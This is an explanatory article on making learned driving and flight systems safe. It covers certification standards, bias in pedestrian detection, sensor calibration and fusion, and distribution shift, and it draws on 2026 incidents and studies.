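# Safe and robust AI in driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft

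## What changes when a learned system drives or flies?

In driverless cars and autonomous aircraft, software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. Autopilots have held aircraft on course for more than a century, and cruise control reached production cars in the 1950s, but those devices follow rules that engineers wrote. The newer element is the learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations containing thousands or many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimisation program changes the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

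Developers use learned components because nobody knows how to write adequate rules for certain tasks, such as recognising a child in a camera image. But the established methods for showing that software is safe rely on tracing written requirements to the individual lines of code that implement them, and a trained network has no such lines.

### One moment of driving

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly behind a large, stopped SUV. The taxi, which had nobody aboard, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately.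 She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March.

A driving system follows a general pattern that Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call "sense-understand-decide-act" in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. In the classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), separate modules handle perception, prediction, planning and control in sequence.

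Sensing comes before all of these. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor adds. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures three-dimensional shape precisely. Cameras pick up colour and text, such as traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. None of them could have detected the girl through a Suburban, so they had no useful data on her until part of her body cleared its edge.

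Perception turns the raw measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. This step is almost always learned. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in many images, and the network is trained to reproduce the boxes. The network usually gives each detection a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the car will react. Raising the threshold causes more misses, meaning failures to detect a real hazard, while lowering it causes more false alarms, meaning reactions to hazards that are not there. A false alarm can also cause a crash, for example if the car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag and is hit from behind.

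Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, such as whether a girl running from behind an SUV will stop at its edge or keep going. Early systems mostly extrapolated from position and speed, while current ones learn from recorded traffic. Planning then selects the car's trajectory, such as braking in its lane or braking and steering left. For years developers wrote planners by hand, but many now train them. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, usually with conventional feedback software like that in anti-lock brakes.

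All of this has to happen fast. A car at 17 mph travels about 7.6 metres a second, so it moves about three quarters of a metre during each tenth of a second of processing.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

The modular design lets engineers debug, improve or replace one part without touching the others. Its weak points are where one module passes its output to the next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Information also gets lost between modules. For example, an entry such as "pedestrian, 3 metres per second" leaves out where the pedestrian is looking, unless the designers included it.

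An end-to-end network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, without separate stages in between, and the developer trains the whole network on driving behaviour. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. The drawback is that failures are harder to diagnose. If the car fails to brake for a child, a pure end-to-end design has no list of detected objects that an engineer could check to see whether the child was missing from it.

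The contrast is less sharp than the companies' marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is structured. Waymo's own system combines end-to-end training with separate components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. During training, error signals pass backwards through all three, so the first two learn to produce outputs that help the third drive well. The system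 still produces explicit objects and road features that engineers can check, and a separate onboard layer vets each trajectory before the car follows it.

Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. The company based this conclusion on its own trials. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour the firm with the longest record. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's rivals understate how modular their systems are. Wayve's published diagram, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

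### The same steps in an aircraft

Suppose a light aircraft with no radio transponder crosses the path of a descending autonomous aeroplane. The aeroplane's camera records the sky ahead, and a learned component searches the images for other aircraft, which may cover only a few pixels when they are still far enough away to avoid. Tracking software estimates the intruder's course, avoidance logic computes a turn or a climb, and the autopilot flies it. Only the image search needs a learned component, since engineers know how to program the other steps themselves.

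This division of labour is typical of aviation. Satellite and inertial navigation determine the aircraft's position, flight-management software computes the route, and published procedures and air traffic control keep most traffic apart, so written rules cover much more of flying than of driving on a city street. Many aircraft that their makers call autonomous rely almost entirely on this conventional automation. Wisk, a Californian company developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, says its aircraft uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning and that a person on the ground monitors every flight. DOM Magazine's *Reliable Robotics Continues Momentum towards Certification of Autonomous Flight System* describes another such product as navigation and autopilot systems that stay engaged through taxi, take-off and landing.

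Learned functions in aircraft mainly handle tasks that a pilot would do by looking out of the window. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, lists a camera-based landing aid from the company Daedalean and automatic taxiing using computer vision among the uses that European regulators have considered. The developer trains the network, freezes the weights and submits the frozen version for approval, so the function need not keep learning in service. Jon Hanlon of the drone company Zipline told the business aviation association NBAA that "a static set of code, leveraging machine learning" could match or exceed human safety.

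### How ordinary safety engineering works

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Safety engineers start by listing hazards. They rate the severity and likelihood of each one, devise a safeguard, write it down as a requirement, then build the system to meet that requirement and test whether it does.

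Thrust reversers, for example, redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and the hazard is that they could deploy in flight. Aviation engineers call this a failure condition, meaning a failure described by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and graded by severity. A simplified requirement might be that the reversers deploy only if the wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. A programmer can write that as one line of code with two conditions.

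DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, is built around this kind of chain. The worse the failure condition the software could contribute to, the more evidence the developer must produce. Every requirement must trace down to code, and all code must trace back up to a requirement, so that everything in the program has a stated purpose. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the most critical software must also pass coverage testing in which every decision, and every condition within it, takes each possible outcome. The tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. For the thrust reverser, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, then one with each condition false in turn.

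ISO 26262 plays a similar role for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how likely the driver or others are to avoid that harm. Together, the ratings set a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard is based on the premises that danger comes from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or software that departs from its specification, and that a driver is often there to help. The second premise does not hold for a driverless taxi.

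A pedestrian detector can miss a child even when its hardware works and its code runs correctly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, in which a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

Developers use the results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover.

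### Where the chain breaks

Goodloe, who works at NASA, attributes the difficulty to the lack of what he calls an actionable specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check. Formally, if a condition ψ holds before the program runs, then a condition φ must hold when it finishes. φ is easy to write for the thrust reverser, but Goodloe asks what would count as the specification of a hummingbird for a network that identifies birds. The developer has gigabytes of examples but no definition. "Pedestrian" is hard to specify for the same reason. The requirement concerns a person, but the network's input is a grid of pixel values, and Troubitsyna and colleagues regard the mapping between the two as an open problem.

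A neural network's code consists of a few routines that multiply, add and compare, which are the same whether the network detects children or runways. The difference lies in the weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Coverage testing also loses its purpose, because a handful of images may execute every line of code. Some researchers have proposed tests that activate every neuron, the network's basic calculating unit, but Goodloe considers that easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

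The remaining ways to check a learned system are mostly statistical. The developer holds back some examples from training and measures how often the network gets them right. The result helps predict how the network will perform on similar inputs. But nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading, so, as the National Academies report notes, data will always be an incomplete specification. Safety therefore depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs the data doesn't cover.

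Some properties can still be written down exactly. One is local robustness, which requires that a network N give the same answer for every input x close to a chosen input x₀:

N(x) = N(x₀) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

For small networks, software tools can prove that a tiny change to an image won't change its label, but not that the label was right in the first place. Learned components are also easier to check when engineers already understand the task. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, which warns of mid-air collisions and recommends manoeuvres. Because people can build collision avoidance by conventional means, they know what to check a learned version against.

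The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in a 2021 paper that scrutiny should move towards the data and the training process (reported in Aviation Today, 2021). It called this approach learning assurance, which is being developed in new European rules.

### Operating limits and levels of automation

No test set covers every situation a vehicle or aircraft could meet, so developers specify the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), include the roads or airspace, weather, light, speed and traffic. For example, the ODD of a motorway system might specify dry weather and daylight. Evidence that the system is safe applies within its ODD.

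Two scales describe how much the human still does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and EASA (2026) grades AI in aviation from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| SAE 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| SAE 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
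| SAE 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| SAE 3 | Drives within its ODD | Takes over on request |
| SAE 4 | Drives within its ODD and reaches a safe stop unaided | Has no duty to take over |
| SAE 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Has no duty to take over |
| EASA 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
| EASA 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
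| EASA 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Works with it and oversees it |
| EASA 3 | Runs operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

The safe stop at Level 4 is a minimal risk condition, the stable state a vehicle moves into when it cannot continue. People can still have a role at Level 4. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. This is remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle from a distance but does not continuously steer it.

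The SAE and EASA scales measure different things. SAE's levels depend on who does the driving, regardless of how the software was developed, while EASA's apply only to AI-based systems. Wisk's air taxi would carry no pilot, but by the company's description it has no AI-based systems, so EASA's levels would not apply to it. Daedalean's landing aid, which helps a pilot in the cockpit, falls in EASA's Level 1.

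### What operates in late 2026

Driverless taxis are an established commercial service in several American cities. Waymo reported more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, up from "well over 100 million" in December 2025.

Autonomous aircraft are far behind driverless cars. Electric air taxis that take off vertically, known as eVTOLs, have attracted the most attention, and most American designs begin with a pilot on board. None earned type certification, the US regulator's approval of a design, in the year covered by AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Wisk opened a landing site in November to test navigation in low visibility and landings without GPS, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). The company plans to certify its aircraft before the end of the decade.

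In September, a converted Cessna Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States, taxiing, taking off, navigating and landing by itself. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs, while staff supervised from as far as 2,323 miles away. Before the tour, the programme had logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026). By comparison, Waymo's mileage amounts to more than six million hours of driving, even assuming an average of 30 mph, which is fast for city traffic. EASA expects AI to enter aviation in small steps in the near term, mostly as support for human decisions.

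## How do developers deal with biased data and faulty sensor readings?

In driverless vehicles, "bias" can mean a flaw in the training data or in a sensor, and the remedies for one do little for the other. Training data are biased when they contain too few examples of some people, objects or places, or label them wrongly. A detector trained on such data may work well for most pedestrians but badly for wheelchair users, in which case collecting more images of wheelchair users can help. A sensor is biased when its readings are wrong in a consistent direction, as when a camera points half a degree too far to the left. Developers can correct this by realigning the camera.

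### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a test set contains 980 adults on foot and 20 wheelchair users. The detector finds 96% of the adults on foot, or about 941, and 70% of the wheelchair users, or 14. Overall, it finds about 955 of the 1,000 people, or 95.5%. A developer who checks only this total will see a rate just half a point below the rate for adults on foot, even though the detector misses wheelchair users more than seven times as often.

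When training minimises the average error, improving on a group that makes up 2% of the examples lowers that average only slightly. Developers therefore have to measure errors separately for each group, which few did for pedestrian detection before 2019.

### Who gets missed

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran eight general-purpose detectors on street images from New York and the San Francisco area. They sorted the pedestrians into lighter and darker skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification. To score a detector, researchers measure how closely its box around a person matches the human-drawn one:

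overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Wilson and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both misses and false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap a person's labeled box by at least 0.75, the detectors scored 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 0.5, they scored 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found the two groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box can put a person slightly in the wrong place, which is usually less dangerous than missing them. The comparison included only 100 darker-skinned people. The team calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000, along with 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

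Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on four sets of images and reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. The revised version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, withdraws that result. It reports that the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both versions use the same eight detectors and 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors. The labels came from Wilson and colleagues, so this study is not fully independent of theirs.

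The revised version gives these average miss rates:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The evidence on skin tone is weak and mixed. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tested one detector in various weather conditions, found an effect of skin tone and body size, but the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene.

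The evidence for an age gap is much stronger. Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse results for children, and in the study by Li and colleagues every detector missed children more often than adults. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because smaller bodies fill fewer pixels. Their data contained only 591 children, about 70 of them at night, so the size of the night-time gap is uncertain. The detectors also missed women and girls more often than men and boys, but only at night, by 3.4 percentage points.

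Pedestrian detection also depends on posture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and tested eight detectors. The detectors did worse on people standing with their legs together and on people seen from the side, which is the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car. Hidden legs reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. Parked cars often hide ankles, and at one score threshold a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 6 percentage points for the best detector and about 32 for one of the weaker ones.

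Researchers still lack basic measurements of how reliably driverless cars detect wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that the major driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. Their own dataset has more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, but the people are graduate students acting out scenes in a Montreal car park, filmed from a pole four metres high. The benchmark mainly tests how well detectors tell nine categories apart, rather than how often a car would fail to notice a wheelchair user at all. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) provides 467 test images for recognising types of wheelchair, as part of work to make automated vehicles more accessible to wheelchair users.

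Bias can also enter after detection, when software decides whether to stop. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models 3,157 written traffic scenes in which someone was about to cross, changing only the description of the pedestrian. A small version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 yielded to 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not given. It yielded to only 10% of those described as paralysed, though it may have taken the word to mean that the person could not step into the road. Another small model, Llama-3.1, stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time and for every other disability group at least 99.6% of the time. When given street photographs, image-reading models typically chose to stop in 1% to 30% of cases, even where they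 had judged that the pedestrian needed the car to stop. None of the models tested drives a commercial car. A developer would have to retrain such a model heavily before using it, and the retraining could reduce or increase the bias.

### How far the results carry over to real cars

Tests of production cars give more direct evidence. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. Over 167 runs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, they varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

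Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the dummies in the institute's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. A system can score well on a test that uses one outfit even if it works mainly for that outfit.

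The effect of pedestrians' clothing on automatic braking varies from car to car. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, compared ordinary clothes with the fluorescent, reflective outfit that road workers wear. At night, a Honda Accord avoided two of five collisions with ordinary clothes and none with the reflective outfit. A Chevrolet Malibu improved from one to three with the reflective outfit and a Tesla Model 3 from four to five, while a Toyota Camry avoided all five in both conditions. With only five runs per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

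Driverless taxis have better sensors than these cars, and the research detectors had only single camera images. A vehicle that films continuously gets many chances to detect someone, but its errors are not independent, because a type of wheelchair that is unfamiliar to the software in one image is also unfamiliar in the next. If the errors were independent, a detector that missed a wheelchair user in 30% of images would miss the same person in five consecutive images only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less, and a planner can brake for a solid object that the software has failed to identify as a person.

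These advantages make the published miss rates a poor estimate for a driverless taxi, but they don't remove the reasons for the age gap. A child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult and is more easily hidden behind a parked car. Better sensors probably shrink the gap without closing it, but operators have not published the detection rates by age or disability that would show its size.

### Repairing the data

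Engineers start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. They list the attributes that could affect pedestrian detection, such as lighting, road type, distance, posture, mobility aids and how much of the person is hidden. They then set a minimum number of examples for each combination, count what they have and collect the missing ones. For a camera-based landing aid, the list would include runway widths, slopes, markings and approach angles. Aviation regulators are beginning to require this kind of planning.

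The number of combinations grows quickly. Six attributes with five values each produce 15,625 combinations, so a team may settle for covering all 375 pairs of values from different attributes. Coverage targets also only help with attributes that somebody thought to list, and few engineers would have listed reflective strips before the IIHS test.

Next, the developer audits the labels. Two people label the same sample independently, and the team measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

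κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If almost everyone in the images is an adult, two careless annotators will agree most of the time. With 97% observed agreement and 94% expected, κ is only 0.5. Li and colleagues reached κ values between 0.83 and 0.93 for age.

Annotators can agree closely on labels that don't suit the task. Wilson and colleagues noticed that one dataset's boxes for people often included their umbrellas and suitcases, while another's usually left them out, a difference large enough to lower a strict overlap score. Annotators face the same choice with wheelchairs, and Liu and colleagues labeled the chair and its occupant as one unit. Audits also tend to leave out the people who are hardest to label, and detectors may miss those same people. Wilson and colleagues set aside small images because annotators could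 not agree on them, then excluded 29% of the larger training images because they had no clear skin-tone label.

An operator with many vehicles can search its recordings for rare cases. Software flags moments when the car braked hard, when two sensors disagreed or when the detector's score was close to the threshold. Staff label the useful ones, retrain the network and check that it hasn't become worse at anything else. However, a car cannot flag a person whom none of its software detected. Developers partly address this by running a larger model over the recording afterwards. If a pedestrian is clearly visible at one moment, the model can trace the person back through the earlier images in which the car missed them.

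Some events, such as a pedestrian or cyclist falling, are rare even in data from a large fleet. road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026) describes a Waymo patent filing for recognising these falls by tracking several points on the body with cameras and lasers. A patent filing does not show how well the method works on the road.

Reweighting makes errors on a small group count for more during training. In simplified form, the program minimises

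L = Σ (α_g / N_g) × (sum of the errors on group g)

where N_g is the number of examples in group g and α_g is a weight that the developer chooses. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight on darker-skinned pedestrians, that group's strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3. The score for lighter-skinned pedestrians rose too, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Raising the weight to ten widened it again to 5.8. Reweighting adds no new information. If the training data contain 20 wheelchair users, a heavy weight may simply lead the network to memorise those 20.

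Developers can create synthetic examples, such as a simulated wheelchair user on a thousand street corners, in any light, with exact labels and no danger to anyone. But a network may learn quirks of the simulation, such as skin or metal that reflects light too smoothly, and then fail on real images. Li and colleagues avoided generated images in their tests for this reason. Developers who train a network on synthetic examples still need real ones to test it.

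Finally, the developer sets a pass mark for each group as well as for the whole test. In the example at the start of this section, a rule that every group must reach 94% would have stopped the release. But small samples make these rates hard to measure. Finding 14 out of 20 wheelchair users is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. To measure a rate of 96% to within two points, the developer needs about 370 separate encounters, and ten consecutive images of one person don't count as ten. A team can also meet a pass mark by lowering the detector's threshold, which produces more false alarms. Tests can't determine how large a gap between groups is tolerable, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

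### When a sensor is consistently wrong

Every measurement contains the true value plus two kinds of error:

reading = true value + b + noise

The noise varies from one reading to the next, so averaging 100 independent readings reduces it tenfold. The bias b stays the same however many readings the system averages. If a camera points half a degree off, every reading places a pedestrian who is 50 metres away about 44 centimetres to one side. This error can be enough for the system to place someone in the lane when they are standing on the kerb.

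Calibration means measuring a sensor's bias and subtracting it. At the factory, technicians point each camera at a printed pattern of known size to correct for lens distortion. They then measure each sensor's position and orientation on the vehicle. The sensors' clocks must also match, because at a closing speed of 15 metres a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts an object by 75 centimetres. Heat, vibration or a replaced windscreen can make the calibration inaccurate, so many vehicles recalibrate as they drive, for example by checking that the edge of a building in the lidar data lines up with the same edge in the camera image. Even if the edges line up, both sensors could still be wrong, and only an outside reference, such as a surveyed landmark, can reveal a shared error.

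In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software that used no machine learning acted on false readings from a single sensor. The program, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. Two vanes measured that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the vane in use read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

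The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both vanes and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

### Cross-checks and voting

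When two sensors disagree, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell which sensor caused it. MCAS can then switch off because the aircraft can fly without it, but a driverless car on a motorway needs its perception system to keep working.

With three sensors, a system can take the middle value. If three vanes read 5, 6 and 26 degrees, the average is 12.3 but the median is 6, so the faulty vane has almost no influence. This method fails when two sensors go wrong together. On a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao in November 2014, two of the three vanes froze at nearly the same angle. The flight computers discarded the third, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered.

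Cameras, radar and lidar measure different things, so a car cannot just take the median. For a quantity that two sensors both estimate, such as distance, engineers often weight each estimate by its precision:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ is the typical scatter of each sensor's readings. If lidar scatters by 0.1 metres and a camera by 2 metres, lidar gets 400 times the camera's weight. The formula does not correct for bias, so a lidar that always read one metre too far would still get that weight. Comparing it with the camera would not reveal the error, because one metre is well within the camera's scatter.

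The system needs a voting rule to decide whether an object is there. Suppose that each of three sensors misses 5% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when any one sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses about 0.01% of pedestrians but brakes needlessly in 3% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when at least two sensors report one, false alarms fall to 0.03% and misses rise to 0.7%. The actual benefit is smaller because real errors overlap. A parked SUV can block both a camera and a lidar, and fog or glare can weaken several sensors at once.

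Many current systems feed all the sensor data into one network instead of using an explicit vote. The network learns during training how much weight to give each source. It may come to depend almost entirely on the sensor that was most useful in the training data. To counter this, developers blank out one sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work without it.

### The dispute over camera-only designs

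Tesla stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021 and relies on cameras. The company argues that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for that. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which supply training data. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has also argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software must choose between them and the cameras when their readings conflict.

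Musk's point has some merit. Automotive radar picks up strong reflections from bridges and metal signs, and a system that gives them too much weight will brake when the road is clear. But removing the radar also removes evidence that the camera might be wrong. Adding more cameras helps if one breaks or gets dirty, but they all depend on the same light, and the same neural network often processes all their images. Cameras also have to infer distance. When a system does this by comparing two camera views, its error grows with the square of the distance. Lidar measures distance directly, which is one reason Waymo pays for it.

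The braking tests show that adding more types of sensor does not automatically make a system better. Two of the three cars in the IIHS study had radar as well as cameras. The third, a Subaru, did best, apparently without radar, since its system is built around a pair of forward cameras. In AAA's night tests, the camera-based Tesla avoided nine collisions out of ten. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it gave a warning on all five runs but never applied the emergency brakes. It hit the dummy twice and avoided it three times only because the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

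None of these cars had lidar, and all of them have a human driver who remains responsible, so the tests cannot show whether cameras alone are enough for a driverless car. A fairer comparison would be to train one driving system with and without lidar and radar, then run both versions through the same recorded hazards. Waymo and Tesla differ in software, maps, training data and operating areas as well as sensors, so a difference in their crash rates would not show how much the sensors contributed.

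## What happens when conditions change?

Good training data and well-calibrated sensors prepare a vehicle for the conditions its developer sampled, but conditions keep changing after launch. Snow covers lane markings, a city redesigns a junction, or electric scooters become popular. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. A detector that finds 96% of pedestrians in dry daylight may find far fewer in sleet, and its performance there has to be measured before the developer can know how many.

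### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "stop here". The training data contain a certain mix of inputs, P(x), and a certain relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), and either can change.

| Kind of shift | What changes | On the road | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs look different, but the correct answers stay the same | Snow covers the lane markings | A wet runway reflects the lights around it |
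| Label shift | Some answers become more or less common | A university town has far more scooters | Gliders fill the sky around an airfield at weekends |
| Novel class | Something outside the training categories appears | An overturned lorry lies across the lanes | A paraglider crosses in front of a detector trained on aeroplanes |
| Concept shift | The same input calls for a different answer | A red light that allows a right turn in Los Angeles forbids one in New York City | A runway closed at short notice looks the same as it did the day before |

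Adding snowy images to the training data helps with covariate shift. Label shift has a cheaper remedy, because the developer can correct the network's output for the new frequencies:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in the new place ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose gliders make up 1% of the traffic in the training data, and the detector gives a distant shape a 10% chance of being a glider. At an airfield where gliders make up 20% of traffic, the same shape has a 73% chance of being a glider, because the odds rise from 1:9 to about 2.75:1.

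Concept shift is harder to deal with. Even an unlimited number of runway photographs would not show that a runway is closed today, so the system needs another source of information, such as an official notice, an up-to-date map or the local traffic law.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

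| | The system copes | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Tests confirm that the car brakes for a pedestrian in daylight | The camera cannot read a traffic light with low sun behind it |
| Unknown to the developer | Nobody has tested the situation, but the car would manage | Nobody has tested the situation, and the car would do something dangerous |

The low sun is a triggering condition, a specific feature of a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system. It exposes an existing weakness in the camera, which has limited ability to handle very bright and very dark areas in one image. The developer can fix the weakness, for example with a better camera, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD).

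Unknown failures are harder to deal with than known ones. To find them, teams brainstorm with experts, vary scenarios at random in simulation and drive many miles on real roads. The IIHS braking tests showed that reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes were a triggering condition for two of the cars, which was probably unknown before the tests.

Searching can't prove that no dangers remain, but a developer can estimate how often new types of event will appear. Under a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for wartime codebreaking, the chance that the next event is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 120 types appear only once, about 1.2% of future unusual events will be of a type the developer has never seen. The estimate assumes that future events come from the same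 mix as past ones, so it no longer holds when the fleet moves to a new city.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

During operation, out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data. The vehicle can then slow down, stop or switch to a simpler system.

The simplest method uses the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects produces a raw score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

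pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1 across the known categories, so the network cannot output "none of these". An overturned lorry might get raw scores of 8 for "car", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian", which convert to 99.7% confidence that it is a car.

To build an ensemble, the developer trains perhaps five networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This takes five times as much computation, and the networks can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same examples.

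Other methods look inside the network. Just before its final layer, a network has reduced the image to a list of a few hundred numbers, called features. Images of similar things usually produce similar features, so the developer can record where the training examples lie and measure how far away a new input falls. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

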